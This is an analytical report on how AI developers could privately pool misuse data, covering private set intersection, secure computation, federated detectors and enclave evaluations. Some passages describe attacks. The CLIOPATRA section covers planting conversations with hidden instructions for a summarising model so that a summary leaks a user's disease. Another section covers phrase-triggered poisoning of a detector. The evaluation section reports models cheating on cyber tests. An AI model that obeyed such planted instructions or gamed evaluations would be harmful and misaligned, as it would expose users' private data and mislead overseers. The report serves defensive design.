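PSI also works with lists of very different lengths. Password Checkup, a browser extension that Google launched in 2019, compares a person's login with more than 4 billion credentials known to be unsafe, without Google learning the login (Google, 2019). The person sees the warning and decides what to do, and a false alarm leads at worst to an unnecessary password change, whereas a false match between AI developers could make someone lose their account.

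### Revealing only a count or a total

A small change to the protocol hides which entries match. In the toy example, lab B returned lab A's numbers in order, so A could tell that its second address was the shared one. If B shuffles the numbers first, A learns only that one of its two addresses matched. Two labs could use this version to check whether they are dealing with the same reseller before negotiating a fuller exchange.

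Google's *Private Join and Compute* provides totals as well as the count. Suppose lab B has recorded how many requests each banned account sent. It encrypts each number so that others can add the numbers without reading them, then attaches it to the account's masked address. Lab A finds the matches, adds up their encrypted numbers and returns the result, which only B can decrypt. The labs might learn that they had banned 3,000 of the same accounts, and B would also learn that those accounts had sent it four million requests. B could then judge how much of a campaign came from accounts that A also knew about, without either lab naming an account.

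Google built this for advertisers that want to know how much people spent after seeing their ads. Ion and colleagues say the task suited PSI because the result was valuable, neither company wanted to hand over its data, and nobody needed the answer immediately. The first two conditions also apply to AI developers. The third applies less well because attackers may abandon an account within hours. A nightly comparison would still catch accounts that last for days.

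### Matching reworded prompts

Ordinary PSI misses a match if a single character differs. Fuzzy PSI reports pairs of entries within a chosen distance of each other, so developers could in principle use it to compare prompt fingerprints. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) describes the usual two stages. A coarse step pairs entries that might be close, and a second step privately checks the distance within each pair.

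These protocols are improving quickly. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) reports a protocol 9 to 145 times as fast as earlier methods for one measure of distance, on lists of up to 65,536 entries. But each entry in those tests had at most 16 coordinates. A BinaryShield fingerprint has 768 bits, and the best cut-off in one test allowed up to 276 of them to differ, so how long it would take to compare prompts this way is still unknown.

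Fuzzy PSI reveals every pair that falls within the cut-off, including false matches, and faster protocols would not reduce the number of false matches. At the false-match rate of about 8% estimated for BinaryShield, an innocent prompt compared with 100 fingerprints would match about eight of them. The protocol would disclose many of the entries it was supposed to hide.

### Revealing an entry only if several members hold it

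Six developers comparing lists in pairs would need 15 comparisons, and every match would reveal one company's customer to another. They could instead agree to reveal an entry only if at least t of the n members hold it. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents a protocol of this kind for institutions that want to find network addresses attacking several of them at once.

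When t = 2, the method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. The members share a secret key, which they use to turn each entry into the slope of a line through zero. Member 1 sends the line's height at position 1 to the aggregator, a central computer that doesn't have the key. Member 2 sends the height at position 2, and so on.

If members 1 and 3 both hold an address that gives a slope of 7, member 1 sends 7 and member 3 sends 21. The line through 7 at position 1 and 21 at position 3 passes through zero at position 0, so the aggregator reports a match. If member 2 holds a different address, with a slope of 5, it sends 10. The line through 7 at position 1 and 10 at position 2 misses zero, so the aggregator reports no match. For t = 3 the members use parabolas instead of lines. Any two points fit some parabola through zero, so the aggregator can't recognise a match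 until a third member holds the entry. The real protocol uses remainders, as in the earlier toy example, but with a much larger prime.

The aggregator learns which members share an entry but not what the entry is. Each member learns only which of its own entries reached the threshold. A developer that the attackers haven't reached yet doesn't hold the entry, so it gets no warning unless the others send one separately.

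Arpaci and colleagues tested the protocol on a week of connection logs from 54 Canadian institutions, collected by CANARIE, which operates their shared research network. Every hour, they looked for outside addresses that had contacted at least three institutions. An average run involved 33 institutions, and its longest list held about 144,000 addresses. The aggregator took 170 seconds on an 80-core server, whereas the previous best protocol would have needed days. The slowest run, with 40 institutions, took 438 seconds.

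The institutions must also prepare their data beforehand. The design implies that each would send about 8.6 million numbers per run, or roughly 70 MB. The aggregator would have less work with a group of AI developers, because it has to try every combination of three members, and there are only 20 of those among six developers, compared with 5,456 among 33 institutions.

The test shows that hourly matching is feasible, but CANARIE had not adopted the protocol at the time of the paper. It already used the three-institution rule to detect attacks, but its members sent it their logs in plain text.

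The basic version also depends on the aggregator staying independent of the members. If any member gave it the secret key, the aggregator could test guesses against everyone's list. Another version divides the key among several holders, at least one of which must not collude with the aggregator. Preparation takes members about ten times as long, but one of them can act as the aggregator, which could help developers that can't agree on a neutral party.

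### Guessing a rival's customers

A member can still enter guesses in the run itself, such as the addresses of companies it hopes to win as clients. The matches reveal the most if a rival has entered its full customer list instead of only its banned accounts, because they then show which of those companies the rival already serves.

*Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022) explains that a protocol that withstands malicious participants can't prevent this, because a member can still choose its own input.

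Revealing only the count of shared entries slows a guesser down. In the simplest attack, described in *Learning from Functionality Outputs* (Falzon and Tang, 2025), a developer adds one guessed entry, runs the protocol again and sees whether the count rises. Testing guesses in groups is quicker. If one of 1,024 guesses is right, a developer can find it in 11 runs by testing the whole group and then repeatedly halving it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents more efficient attacks of this sort. In an example based on COVID-19 contact tracing, one attack identified about 26 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs.

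Totals can reveal more in a single run. If the guesser attaches the numbers 1, 10 and 100 to three addresses, a total of 110 means that the second and third are on the rival's list. Google's deployed system was designed for totals of up to 32 bits, so a guesser using powers of two could test 32 addresses per run.

Falzon and Tang extended this attack to a newer version of Private Join and Compute, in which both sides attach numbers to their entries and the protocol multiplies each matching pair and adds up the results. If the rival's numbers are between 0 and 100, the guesser can attach 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 to its three addresses. If the total is 4,070,000, the guesser learns that the rival's number is 70 for the second address and 4 for the third, and that the first address is either absent or has the value 0.

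They also developed attacks that need less extreme numbers. The table shows how many runs a guesser would need to find which 10 of 1,000 guesses are on a rival's list and the number attached to each.

| Method | Runs | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Test one guess at a time | 1,000 | The rival's list stays the same |
| Test random mixtures of guesses and decode the results with a signal-processing method | 133 | Few of the guesses are right; one version tolerates a little noise |
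| Test mixtures based on a Fourier transform | 20 | The guesser knows how many are right; a little noise causes errors |
| Attach widely spaced numbers to all the guesses | 1 | The system accepts enormous numbers |

### False entries and misleading matches

A member can also enter an address to harm its owner. If developers compare only banned accounts, a false entry matters only when another company has already banned the same person, though it could make a mistaken ban harder to overturn. If they check one company's banned accounts against another's customers, a single false entry can put an innocent customer under suspicion. A developer could enter the addresses of its rival's best customers so that the rival investigates them. An outsider could do similar damage by opening an account in someone else's name and misusing it.

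Entries submitted in good faith can also mislead. Everyone on a university network may appear to come from the same network address. Two companies that flag the same person may both be wrong, because their filters are likely to react to similar words. A security researcher who tests several models could end up on every company's list.

A threshold doesn't remove this problem. Arpaci and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rule that CANARIE uses caught 95% of attacks on multiple institutions. That figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how many harmless addresses the rule also catches. A research project that scans the whole internet, for example, would contact far more than three institutions.

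A match also doesn't explain what happened. One company may have banned an account for distillation, while another banned it for an unpaid bill. Developers could attach a reason to each entry, but that would disclose more about their detection rules. A safer approach would be for developers to review their own records after a match, as Lantern's members must do before they act on a signal.

### Keeping members honest

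In authorised PSI, a judge that both sides trust approves entries before the comparison, and unapproved entries can't produce a match. Falzon and Tang suggest that in advertising, the judge could be an auditing firm that verifies purchases. AI developers would need a judge that could examine the evidence against an account. Such a judge could stop most guesses and false entries, but it would see users' data, and a review that took days would be too slow for accounts that last only hours.

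*Re-visiting Authorized Private Set Intersection* (Falzon and Markatou, 2025) proposes showing the judge only part of a list, which protects more of the data but leaves the hidden entries unchecked. The protocol also needs a lot of bandwidth, which *Bandwidth Efficient Partial Authorized PSI* (Koster, Falzon and Markatou, 2025) aims to reduce. Both lists need checking because either side could enter guesses or false accusations. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) describes a scheme that validates every participant's data.

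Members could also commit to their lists in advance. In *PICS* (Goel, Miao and colleagues, 2026), each member publishes a code that fixes the contents of its list without revealing them, then proves in every run that it is using the same list. This blocks attacks that depend on changing the list between runs, but not guesses that were in the list from the start. Misuse lists also need new entries every day, and each update lets a member add more guesses. A cap on list length would limit how many guesses fit into one run, and *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026) describes a protocol that enforces such a cap.

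Limits on the number of runs help most when the protocol reveals only a count. With one run a day, the search through 1,024 guesses would take 11 days, but a full comparison gives all the answers in one run. Raguso and colleagues warn against basing the limit on the best attack known today, because attacks improve. They add that a participant could evade the limit by joining under several identities, though this would be difficult in a small group of well-known companies.

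Adding noise to a count or total is less promising. Falzon and Tang could recover exact values when the noise was small. Raguso and colleagues report that some of the attacks in Jiang, Du and Yan's *AnonPSI* (2023) still worked against a version of PSI with differential privacy. Noise large enough to stop these attacks could also hide a small overlap that the developers needed to see.

A threshold makes each guess less likely to succeed. If t = 3, one developer's guess produces a match only if two others hold the same entry. But if a second dishonest member enters the same guess, only one honest member needs to hold it. The threshold also prevents honest members from learning about an attacker until it has reached three of them.

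Random audits would cause less delay, because they can happen after the comparison. Suppose a developer hides 200 guesses in a list of 10,000 entries, and an auditor asks for the evidence behind 100 entries chosen at random. The auditor has about an 87% chance of picking at least one guess. With 20 guesses the chance falls to about 18%, so audits work much better against large-scale probing than against a few targeted guesses. The auditor would still see some users' records, and a determined cheat could fabricate evidence. But for a few companies bound by contract, audits and a cap on list length are probably the best place to start, since neither would slow a daily comparison.

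## Secure computation of joint statistics and shared detectors

Developers may also want joint statistics, such as how many serious jailbreaks they had in total last month or which safeguard fails most often. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets them compute these while each keeps its own input hidden. Related methods can train a shared misuse detector on records that never leave the companies that hold them.

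### Adding up hidden numbers

The simplest method is additive secret sharing. Suppose three labs had 120, 45 and 300 jailbreaks last month and want to know only the total. They agree to calculate modulo 1,000, which means keeping the last three digits of every sum. Each lab splits its count into three shares, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to the count. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other labs.

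| | Share held by lab A | Share held by lab B | Share held by lab C | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's count | 400 | 550 | 170 | 120 |
| Lab B's count | 210 | 615 | 220 | 45 |
| Lab C's count | 905 | 30 | 365 | 300 |
| Total the lab publishes | 515 | 195 | 755 | 465 |

Lab A's shares add up to 1,120, which leaves 120 after subtracting the modulus of 1,000. Each lab adds up the shares it holds and publishes the result. The three published totals add up to 1,465, which leaves 465, the true sum. Lab B received the number 550 from lab A, but it would have been just as likely to receive 550 if A's count had been 0 or 999. From the sum and its own count, B can work out only that A and C had 420 jailbreaks between them. The modulus must be larger than any possible total, because a true total of 1,465 would also have come out as 465.

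This protects the counts from semi-honest participants. A malicious lab could mislead the others by publishing a false total, then work out the right answer for itself because it knows how much it changed the total. A lab that drops out halfway also stops the calculation. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (Heilmann, Althaus and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of share, a point on a secret curve, so that a chosen number of participants can finish without the rest. However, the same number of participants could also collude to read everyone's inputs.

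### Multiplication, comparison and division

Addition is cheap because each lab works alone on the shares it holds. To multiply two hidden numbers, x and y, the labs would need products such as A's share of x times B's share of y, and no lab has both. The usual solution is to prepare shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, ab. The labs then use this identity:

xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

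They publish x − a and y − b, which reveal nothing about x and y because a and b are random. Each lab can then compute its share of the answer alone. If x is 6, y is 7, a is 2 and b is 4, the right-hand side is 8 + 16 + 6 + 12, or 42. Every multiplication uses up one prepared set of random numbers and requires the labs to exchange messages, though one exchange can serve several independent multiplications.

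Comparing two hidden numbers takes more computation. A single share doesn't reveal whether the number behind it is large or small, so protocols commonly break the numbers into bits and operate on the bits, which can take dozens of multiplications for a pair of 32-bit numbers. For division, Heilmann and colleagues start from a rough estimate and improve it over repeated rounds, each of which requires multiplications. If the labs know only that the divisor lies between one and a million, they need about 20 extra rounds. They can often avoid dividing hidden numbers by publishing two totals and dividing one by the other.

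Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues (2022) say in *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* that network traffic usually limits general-purpose MPC to three or four parties. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, needs less communication but more computing. Neither limit matters much for plain sums, which both cases below relied on.

### SCRAM: pooling losses from cyberattacks

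MIT researchers built SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) to pool data on companies' losses from cyberattacks, which companies usually hide. Each company fills in a form with its numbers, encrypts it and sends it to a central server, which adds up the numbers without being able to read them. Nobody can decrypt the result until every company has applied its own key.

Seven large companies took part in the first run in 2020, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, or six according to a later paper by the team. They reported 50 incidents, which the researchers compared with a standard list of nearly 200 security measures to find the most expensive failures. Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorised network ports, and managing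 security logs badly. Every company had said it blocked unauthorised ports. The pooled figures pointed to a weakness that several companies thought they had fixed, whereas a company looking only at its own losses might have blamed bad luck.

Most of the preparation was staff work. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that the researchers chose large firms partly because these had staff who could help design the questions and collect two years of loss data internally. According to Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, staff then had to enter the data by hand on computers with no network connection, and one firm's data was still in the wrong format. Neither account includes the number of hours this took. Many other firms were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing.

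A later run, described by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues in *Mind the Gap*, covered 25 US firms from one industry, with combined revenue of more than $23 billion. Each firm rated how fully it had put 22 security controls in place, reported every incident that had cost it more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023, and named up to five failed controls for each incident. The firms had four such incidents, which cost $580,000 in total, or an average of $9,280 per firm per year. The participants had expected much larger losses. Several suspected that firms willing to join such a study were better defended than most, and the same could be true of AI developers that volunteer their figures.

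Each firm received the group's averages and a formula it could use to estimate its own risk without sharing the result. But the formula is based on four incidents and several judgment calls, including how much worse than average security had been at the firm with the largest loss.

### The Boston wage-gap study

Employers in Greater Boston have pooled pay data for about a decade so that the Boston Women's Workforce Council and Boston University can measure the pay gaps between men and women and between white employees and employees of colour. Each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, then sends the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party sends the university only the sum of all the employers' random numbers. The university subtracts this from the sum of the masked totals to get the true sum, as Boston University's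 *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains. This is secret sharing with two shares, and it keeps each employer's pay totals secret as long as the university and the third party don't combine what they hold.

In 2025 the study covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations. On average, women earned 12 cents less than men for every dollar, compared with 21 cents less in 2023, while the racial gap grew from 27 to 31 cents, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Some of the change may reflect which employers took part, since participation is voluntary. An earlier round covered 156,000 employees, according to Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*.

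Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues designed the software for organisations with little expertise and no special equipment (*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*). The employers still have to assemble pay and demographic data for all their full-time local staff every two years. Those that sign the council's compact also commit to quarterly briefings, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). Massachusetts has since chosen the university to build a similar platform for a law that requires employers with at least 100 staff to submit wage data.

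The arithmetic in both cases was simple enough for AI developers to copy. They would find it harder to match Boston's number of participants.

### What a small group gives away

An employer in a group of 101 learns almost nothing about any particular competitor by subtracting its own figure from the total. In a group of three, however, labs B and C can add their counts together and subtract the sum from the total of 465 to get lab A's count of 120.

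A group of 25 can have the same problem if few of its members have anything to report. Reynolds and colleagues published the total loss and the number of firms whose losses fell into each range. Three firms accounted for the entire $580,000. Two had lost between $50,000 and $500,000, and one between $5,000 and $50,000. If one of the first two had lost $150,000, it could work out that the other had lost between $380,000 and $425,000. Reynolds and colleagues used some subtraction of this kind to estimate the largest loss for their risk model.

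They also published how much of the total each failed control accounted for, having divided each incident's cost equally among the controls the firm blamed:

| Failed control | Losses attributed to it |
|---|---|
| Evaluating employees' skills | $325,000 |
| Regular training | $90,000 |
| Testing backups | $75,000 |
| Storing backups offline | $75,000 |
| Multi-factor authentication | $15,000 |

Losses of $325,000, $225,000 and $30,000 would fit all these figures. The first firm would have blamed only skills, the second would have blamed training and both backup controls, and the third would have blamed training and authentication. Other combinations also fit, so this is only a guess, but each additional total rules some out. *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, uses a more systematic version of this reasoning to show that SCRAM's published results reveal sensitive information about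 individual participants.

The labs could use differential privacy, which adds random noise to the total. *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (Byrd and Polychroniadou, 2020) explains a standard method, which sets the average size of the noise to the largest change one contribution could make, divided by the privacy budget. The amount of noise therefore depends on what the labs want to hide. If they want to hide a single jailbreak, the largest change is 1, and with a budget of 1 the published total might be 466 instead of 465. Labs B and C would then calculate that A had 121 jailbreaks instead of 120, which is still accurate enough to be useful to them.

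To hide a lab's entire count, the noise must be much larger. If the labs agree that no count can exceed 500, the noise will average 500 in size, which is more than the total they want to publish, and the published number of jailbreaks would be negative about one time in five. The same noise distorts the total less in a larger group. The table assumes that members average 155 jailbreaks each, as the three labs do.

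| Members | True total | Average error as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 465 | 108% |
| 6 | 930 | 54% |
| 25 | 3,875 | 13% |
| 101 | 15,655 | 3% |

So differential privacy could work for a group as large as Boston's, but the half-dozen leading AI developers would get a figure that was wrong by about half. Magrefty also found existing privacy methods inadequate for small groups and proposed replacements. One of them sorts similar values into clusters and publishes a summary of each cluster.

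The labs could also publish less by computing only whether most of them had more jailbreaks than the month before. This would require secure comparisons, but two colluding labs would learn at most whether the third lab's jailbreaks had increased. For three labs, this is probably a better tradeoff than publishing a noisy total.

### Extracting private details from summaries

Developers may prefer to share written summaries of how people misuse their models, because a count doesn't show what happened. Anthropic already uses a system called Clio, recently renamed Anthropic Insights, to summarise how people use Claude. A language model describes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system groups similar descriptions and discards groups below a minimum size, such as 50 conversations. A larger model summarises each remaining group, and the system then checks the summary for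 private information.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a way past these protections. Suppose an attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn what disease that person has told Claude about. The attacker sends Claude 49 conversations describing a similar patient, and hides instructions in them for the model that will write the summary. The system discards the group if it contains only those 49, but if the target's conversation lands in it too, the group reaches 50 and the summary may name the disease. The attacker has supplied all but one of the conversations, just as labs B and C supplied all but one of the counts.

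Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, using 100 invented medical conversations as targets and 1,000 real chats as background. When Clio used Claude models, the better version of the attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an informed guess that didn't use the summaries. With Qwen models, it succeeded in 81% of cases. A more cautious version gave an answer only when a summary clearly named a disease. With Claude models, it answered for 17% of the targets and was right every time.

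The attack is less effective on larger collections, because the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the target's group. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version of the attack produced an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats and 2% among 100,000, still without a mistake. Those runs left out Clio's final privacy check, but in separate tests Annamalai and colleagues found that such checks missed major leaks. They also made the attack harder to spot by having the summary mention the disease in a request for help with a research paper.

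Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it reported that outside auditors had failed to reidentify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider outsiders who plant conversations. An attacker might have to plant millions of conversations in the live service, but Anthropic's reports on distillation describe companies that sent tens of millions.

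If developers exchanged such summaries, one of them could be the attacker. It could plant conversations in a rival's service, wait for the next shared report, and learn what one of the rival's customers had asked. A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this unless the system could identify which conversations were independent.

### Agreeing on what to count

Even a perfectly protected total has no clear meaning if the labs have counted different things. Anthropic could have entered its February distillation case as three campaigns, 24,000 accounts or 16 million exchanges. Similarly, one lab might count every prompt that gets past its safeguards, while another counts only new techniques.

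Security surveys can also be hard to compare. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) compares a SCRAM survey of municipalities with an insurance survey that asked about many of the same defences. For multi-factor authentication, the SCRAM survey gave an adoption score of 72 out of 100 and the insurance survey gave 24. Weitzner warns that the two are not directly compatible because they used different methods. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*, by Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, reports on the SCRAM survey's data from 83 municipalities.

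Encryption makes such errors harder to catch. An analyst who could see three raw counts of 120, 45 and 300,000 would call the third lab, but one who sees only the total can't tell which lab made the error. SCRAM checks each form before upload, but its researchers can't clean the data afterwards. AI developers would need written definitions, a trial run with invented cases, and software that rejects implausible numbers before encryption. Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues suggest drawing the figures automatically from incident records kept in a common format. This would also avoid the manual work that SCRAM required, but every developer would first have to adopt the format.

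### Training a shared detector

A total can show developers that a kind of attack is becoming more common. To block the next attempt, though, they could jointly train a detector through federated learning. A coordinating server sends every lab the same starting model. Each lab trains the model on its own prompts, labelled as harmful or harmless. It keeps the prompts and sends back the model's new weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model scores a prompt. The server averages the weights and sends the result back to the labs for another round of training.

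The server doesn't have to see any lab's weights. In the method that Byrd and Polychroniadou describe, each pair of labs shares a secret random number. One lab adds it to its weight and the other subtracts it from its own. For example, labs A, B and C might have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one weight. A and B share 40, A and C share −15, and B and C share 7.

| Lab | True weight | Masking | What the server receives |
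|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | + 40 − 15 | 25.2 |
| B | 0.5 | − 40 + 7 | −32.5 |
| C | 0.8 | + 15 − 7 | 8.8 |

The three masked numbers add up to 1.5, exactly as the true ones do, so the server still gets the right average, 0.5.

Byrd and Polychroniadou tested this protocol on real credit-card transactions and produced a shared fraud detector within 30 rounds. However, they simulated the institutions by dividing one data set among imaginary firms, so the test left out the differences in customers, record-keeping and labels that real competitors would have.

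Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, went further by involving real banks, but it used artificial data. It announced in September 2025 that it had run trials with 13 international banks. In one, a model trained by federated learning on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Another tested whether banks could check intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time. Swift planned to use real transactions in a second round.

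Project Aurora, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published in 2023, studied money laundering, also using synthetic data. It compared monitoring by individual institutions with several privacy-protecting ways of pooling information nationally and across borders. Compared with rule-based monitoring by a single institution, the best pooled approaches detected up to three times as many complex laundering schemes and produced up to 80% fewer false alarms. The pooled approaches also used more advanced models that analysed networks of payments, so the improvement may not be due to sharing alone.

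Together these results are reasonable evidence that a shared detector would find schemes that one institution's data can't reveal. They are weaker evidence of how much it would help, because none used several institutions' real records. Someone who invents fraudulent transactions for a test also chooses which clues they contain, and real criminals change their methods when a detector starts catching them. Banks' live fraud exchanges, which rely on intermediaries, are a better test of what pooling achieves in practice.

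### Leaks and poisoned updates

Model updates can reveal information about a lab's prompts even if the prompts never leave the lab. Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues cite attacks that used updates to reconstruct training data or determine whether it included a particular record. The risk grows with the number of training rounds and with the size of the model relative to the data. Even without recovering a prompt, a rival that saw one lab's weights shift sharply towards a certain pattern could infer that the lab was facing a new kind of attack.

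Masking hides each lab's update from the server, but if all the other labs work together, they can still recover the remaining lab's weights, as they can with a simple total. Byrd and Polychroniadou therefore have each participant add noise to its weights before masking them. In the formula they use, the noise needed to protect a single record shrinks as the smallest participant's data set grows, so including a lab with only a few hundred examples could require enough noise to make everyone's detector less accurate. The noise also protects only single records, and a lab may care more about hiding that it has seen thousands of examples of the same attack.

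The finished detector is also sensitive, because attackers with a copy could test attacks on it and then use the ones that got past it against every participating lab. Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues propose keeping the model encrypted and giving users only its predictions. Attackers would then have to test each attempt through a participating lab, which could limit and monitor the queries, though running an encrypted model on every prompt would take more computation.

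Federated learning also lets one participant damage everyone's detector by sending a poisoned update. Suppose a high weight on some pattern makes the detector treat it as suspicious, and two honest labs send weights of 0.6 and 0.7. A third lab could send −1.3, which would bring the average to zero and make the detector ignore the pattern. If the server can see the individual weights, it can reject an extreme value or use the median, here 0.6. It can do neither when the weights are masked, unless the protocol lets each lab prove that its weight lies within an agreed range.

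People outside the group can also poison the detector. If a lab trains on prompts from its own users, outsiders can send it misleading examples, such as harmless requests that contain a rare phrase. The detector might learn to classify any prompt with that phrase as harmless, and nothing would look wrong until someone used the phrase in an attack. Labs could test each new version on attacks they had kept out of the training data, and go back to the previous version if it performed worse. That would catch a general decline fairly reliably, but would miss the phrase if no test contained it.

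## Sharing evaluation results and running joint tests in protected hardware

Developers could also pool their evaluations by running one another's tests. Normally, either the test's owner has to show its questions to a competitor or the competitor has to hand over its model. An enclave, a protected area of a processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its contents, could let them run the test without doing either.

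### Why a score is hard to share

Sharing a score can reveal an unreleased model, and competitors may hurry their own releases in response. Sharing the test can ruin it, because a model trained on the questions will score higher without being any more capable. This can happen by accident, since test questions end up on websites that developers collect as training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites a 2026 finding by Schaeffer and others that score inflation from leaked data grows with model size, so the most advanced models may have the least reliable scores.

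Evaluators therefore try to keep their questions private, but testing a model through its owner's online service means sending the owner every question. The owner can promise not to log them, but the evaluator cannot check. A leak would be more harmful if the test covered dangerous knowledge. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain the correct answers, and each company that holds a copy is another place from which it could leak.

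Even an accurate score means little unless readers know how the test was run. A model that solves a hacking task in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore truthfully report 20% and 89%. Scores also depend on which tools the model can use, how long it may reason and whether the tester has switched off any safeguards. Models sometimes cheat as well. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

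### How an enclave evaluation works

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops.

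Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that uses PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined. In outline, it works like this:

1. The model's owner can provide a mock model, which accepts the same inputs as the real one but contains nothing secret. The evaluator writes its test code against the mock.
2. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
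3. Each side asks for an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running. It contains a hash of every layer of that software, and each side compares the hashes with the values it expects. It also contains a random number that the side has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
4. The model's owner uploads its model and the evaluator its test, both over encrypted connections. Each also uploads its code, and nothing runs until both have approved it.
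5. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed result to whichever side is entitled to it, and shuts down.

A matching hash proves only that the software is the version both sides expected. To know what that software does, a participant must read the source code and rebuild it into an identical copy, or trust someone who has. The lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

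The code can be secret too. A developer may not want an evaluator to see how its model is built, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while a program checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection, so the hidden code could do its calculations without being able to send anything out.

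The agreed result can still leak information, because a dishonest evaluator could write code that disguises part of the model as a score. A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, so it can carry less than seven bits per run, which is tiny compared with the size of a model with billions of weights. The model's written answers can carry far more, and a rival could train on them. But if only a score leaves the enclave, a program inside has to grade the answers, and no person can read them to check the grading.

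### The trials with GPT-2 and Gemini

In 2024 OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support this kind of protection. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old, freely available OpenAI model, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions.

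*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that running the evaluation took under two hours. OpenMined's own account, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), reports that writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the model and data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

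The trial showed that a company and a government body could jointly approve a computation and have the hardware enforce their agreement. It provides little evidence about frontier models. Both the model and the questions were public, so neither side risked anything, and five rows are too few to measure a model's abilities. Anthropic could read the institute's test code, and the outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would normally hide.

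Two years later, Google DeepMind ran a pilot with real secrets. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model already on public sale, in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, supplied questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed the questions, which covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

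OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that, in a pilot evaluation of Gemini, Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. Trask and colleagues don't report the scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them by hand. That is reasonable for a non-profit, but a competing developer in the same role would have obtained Gemini's answers to every question it asked.

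The secrecy also had gaps, because AVERI had to trust Google, the company it was testing, at several points. Google decided that rewriting its model to run only on open-source components would take too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to the test without being able to inspect all the code. AVERI also couldn't independently rebuild the enclave's operating system, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. The pilot still improved on a promise not to log prompts. An ordinary logging system can record test questions by accident, while Google would probably have had to subvert the enclave deliberately to get them.

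Larger models are harder to protect because they must be split across many chips. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each just to store its weights, and more memory to answer questions. The chips would have to exchange encrypted data constantly, and the timing of those messages could reveal how the model works. Beers and Toner wrote that the foundational research problems were solved and mainly engineering remained. That looks optimistic, since OpenMined's report on the same trial lists these timing leaks as a subject for research.

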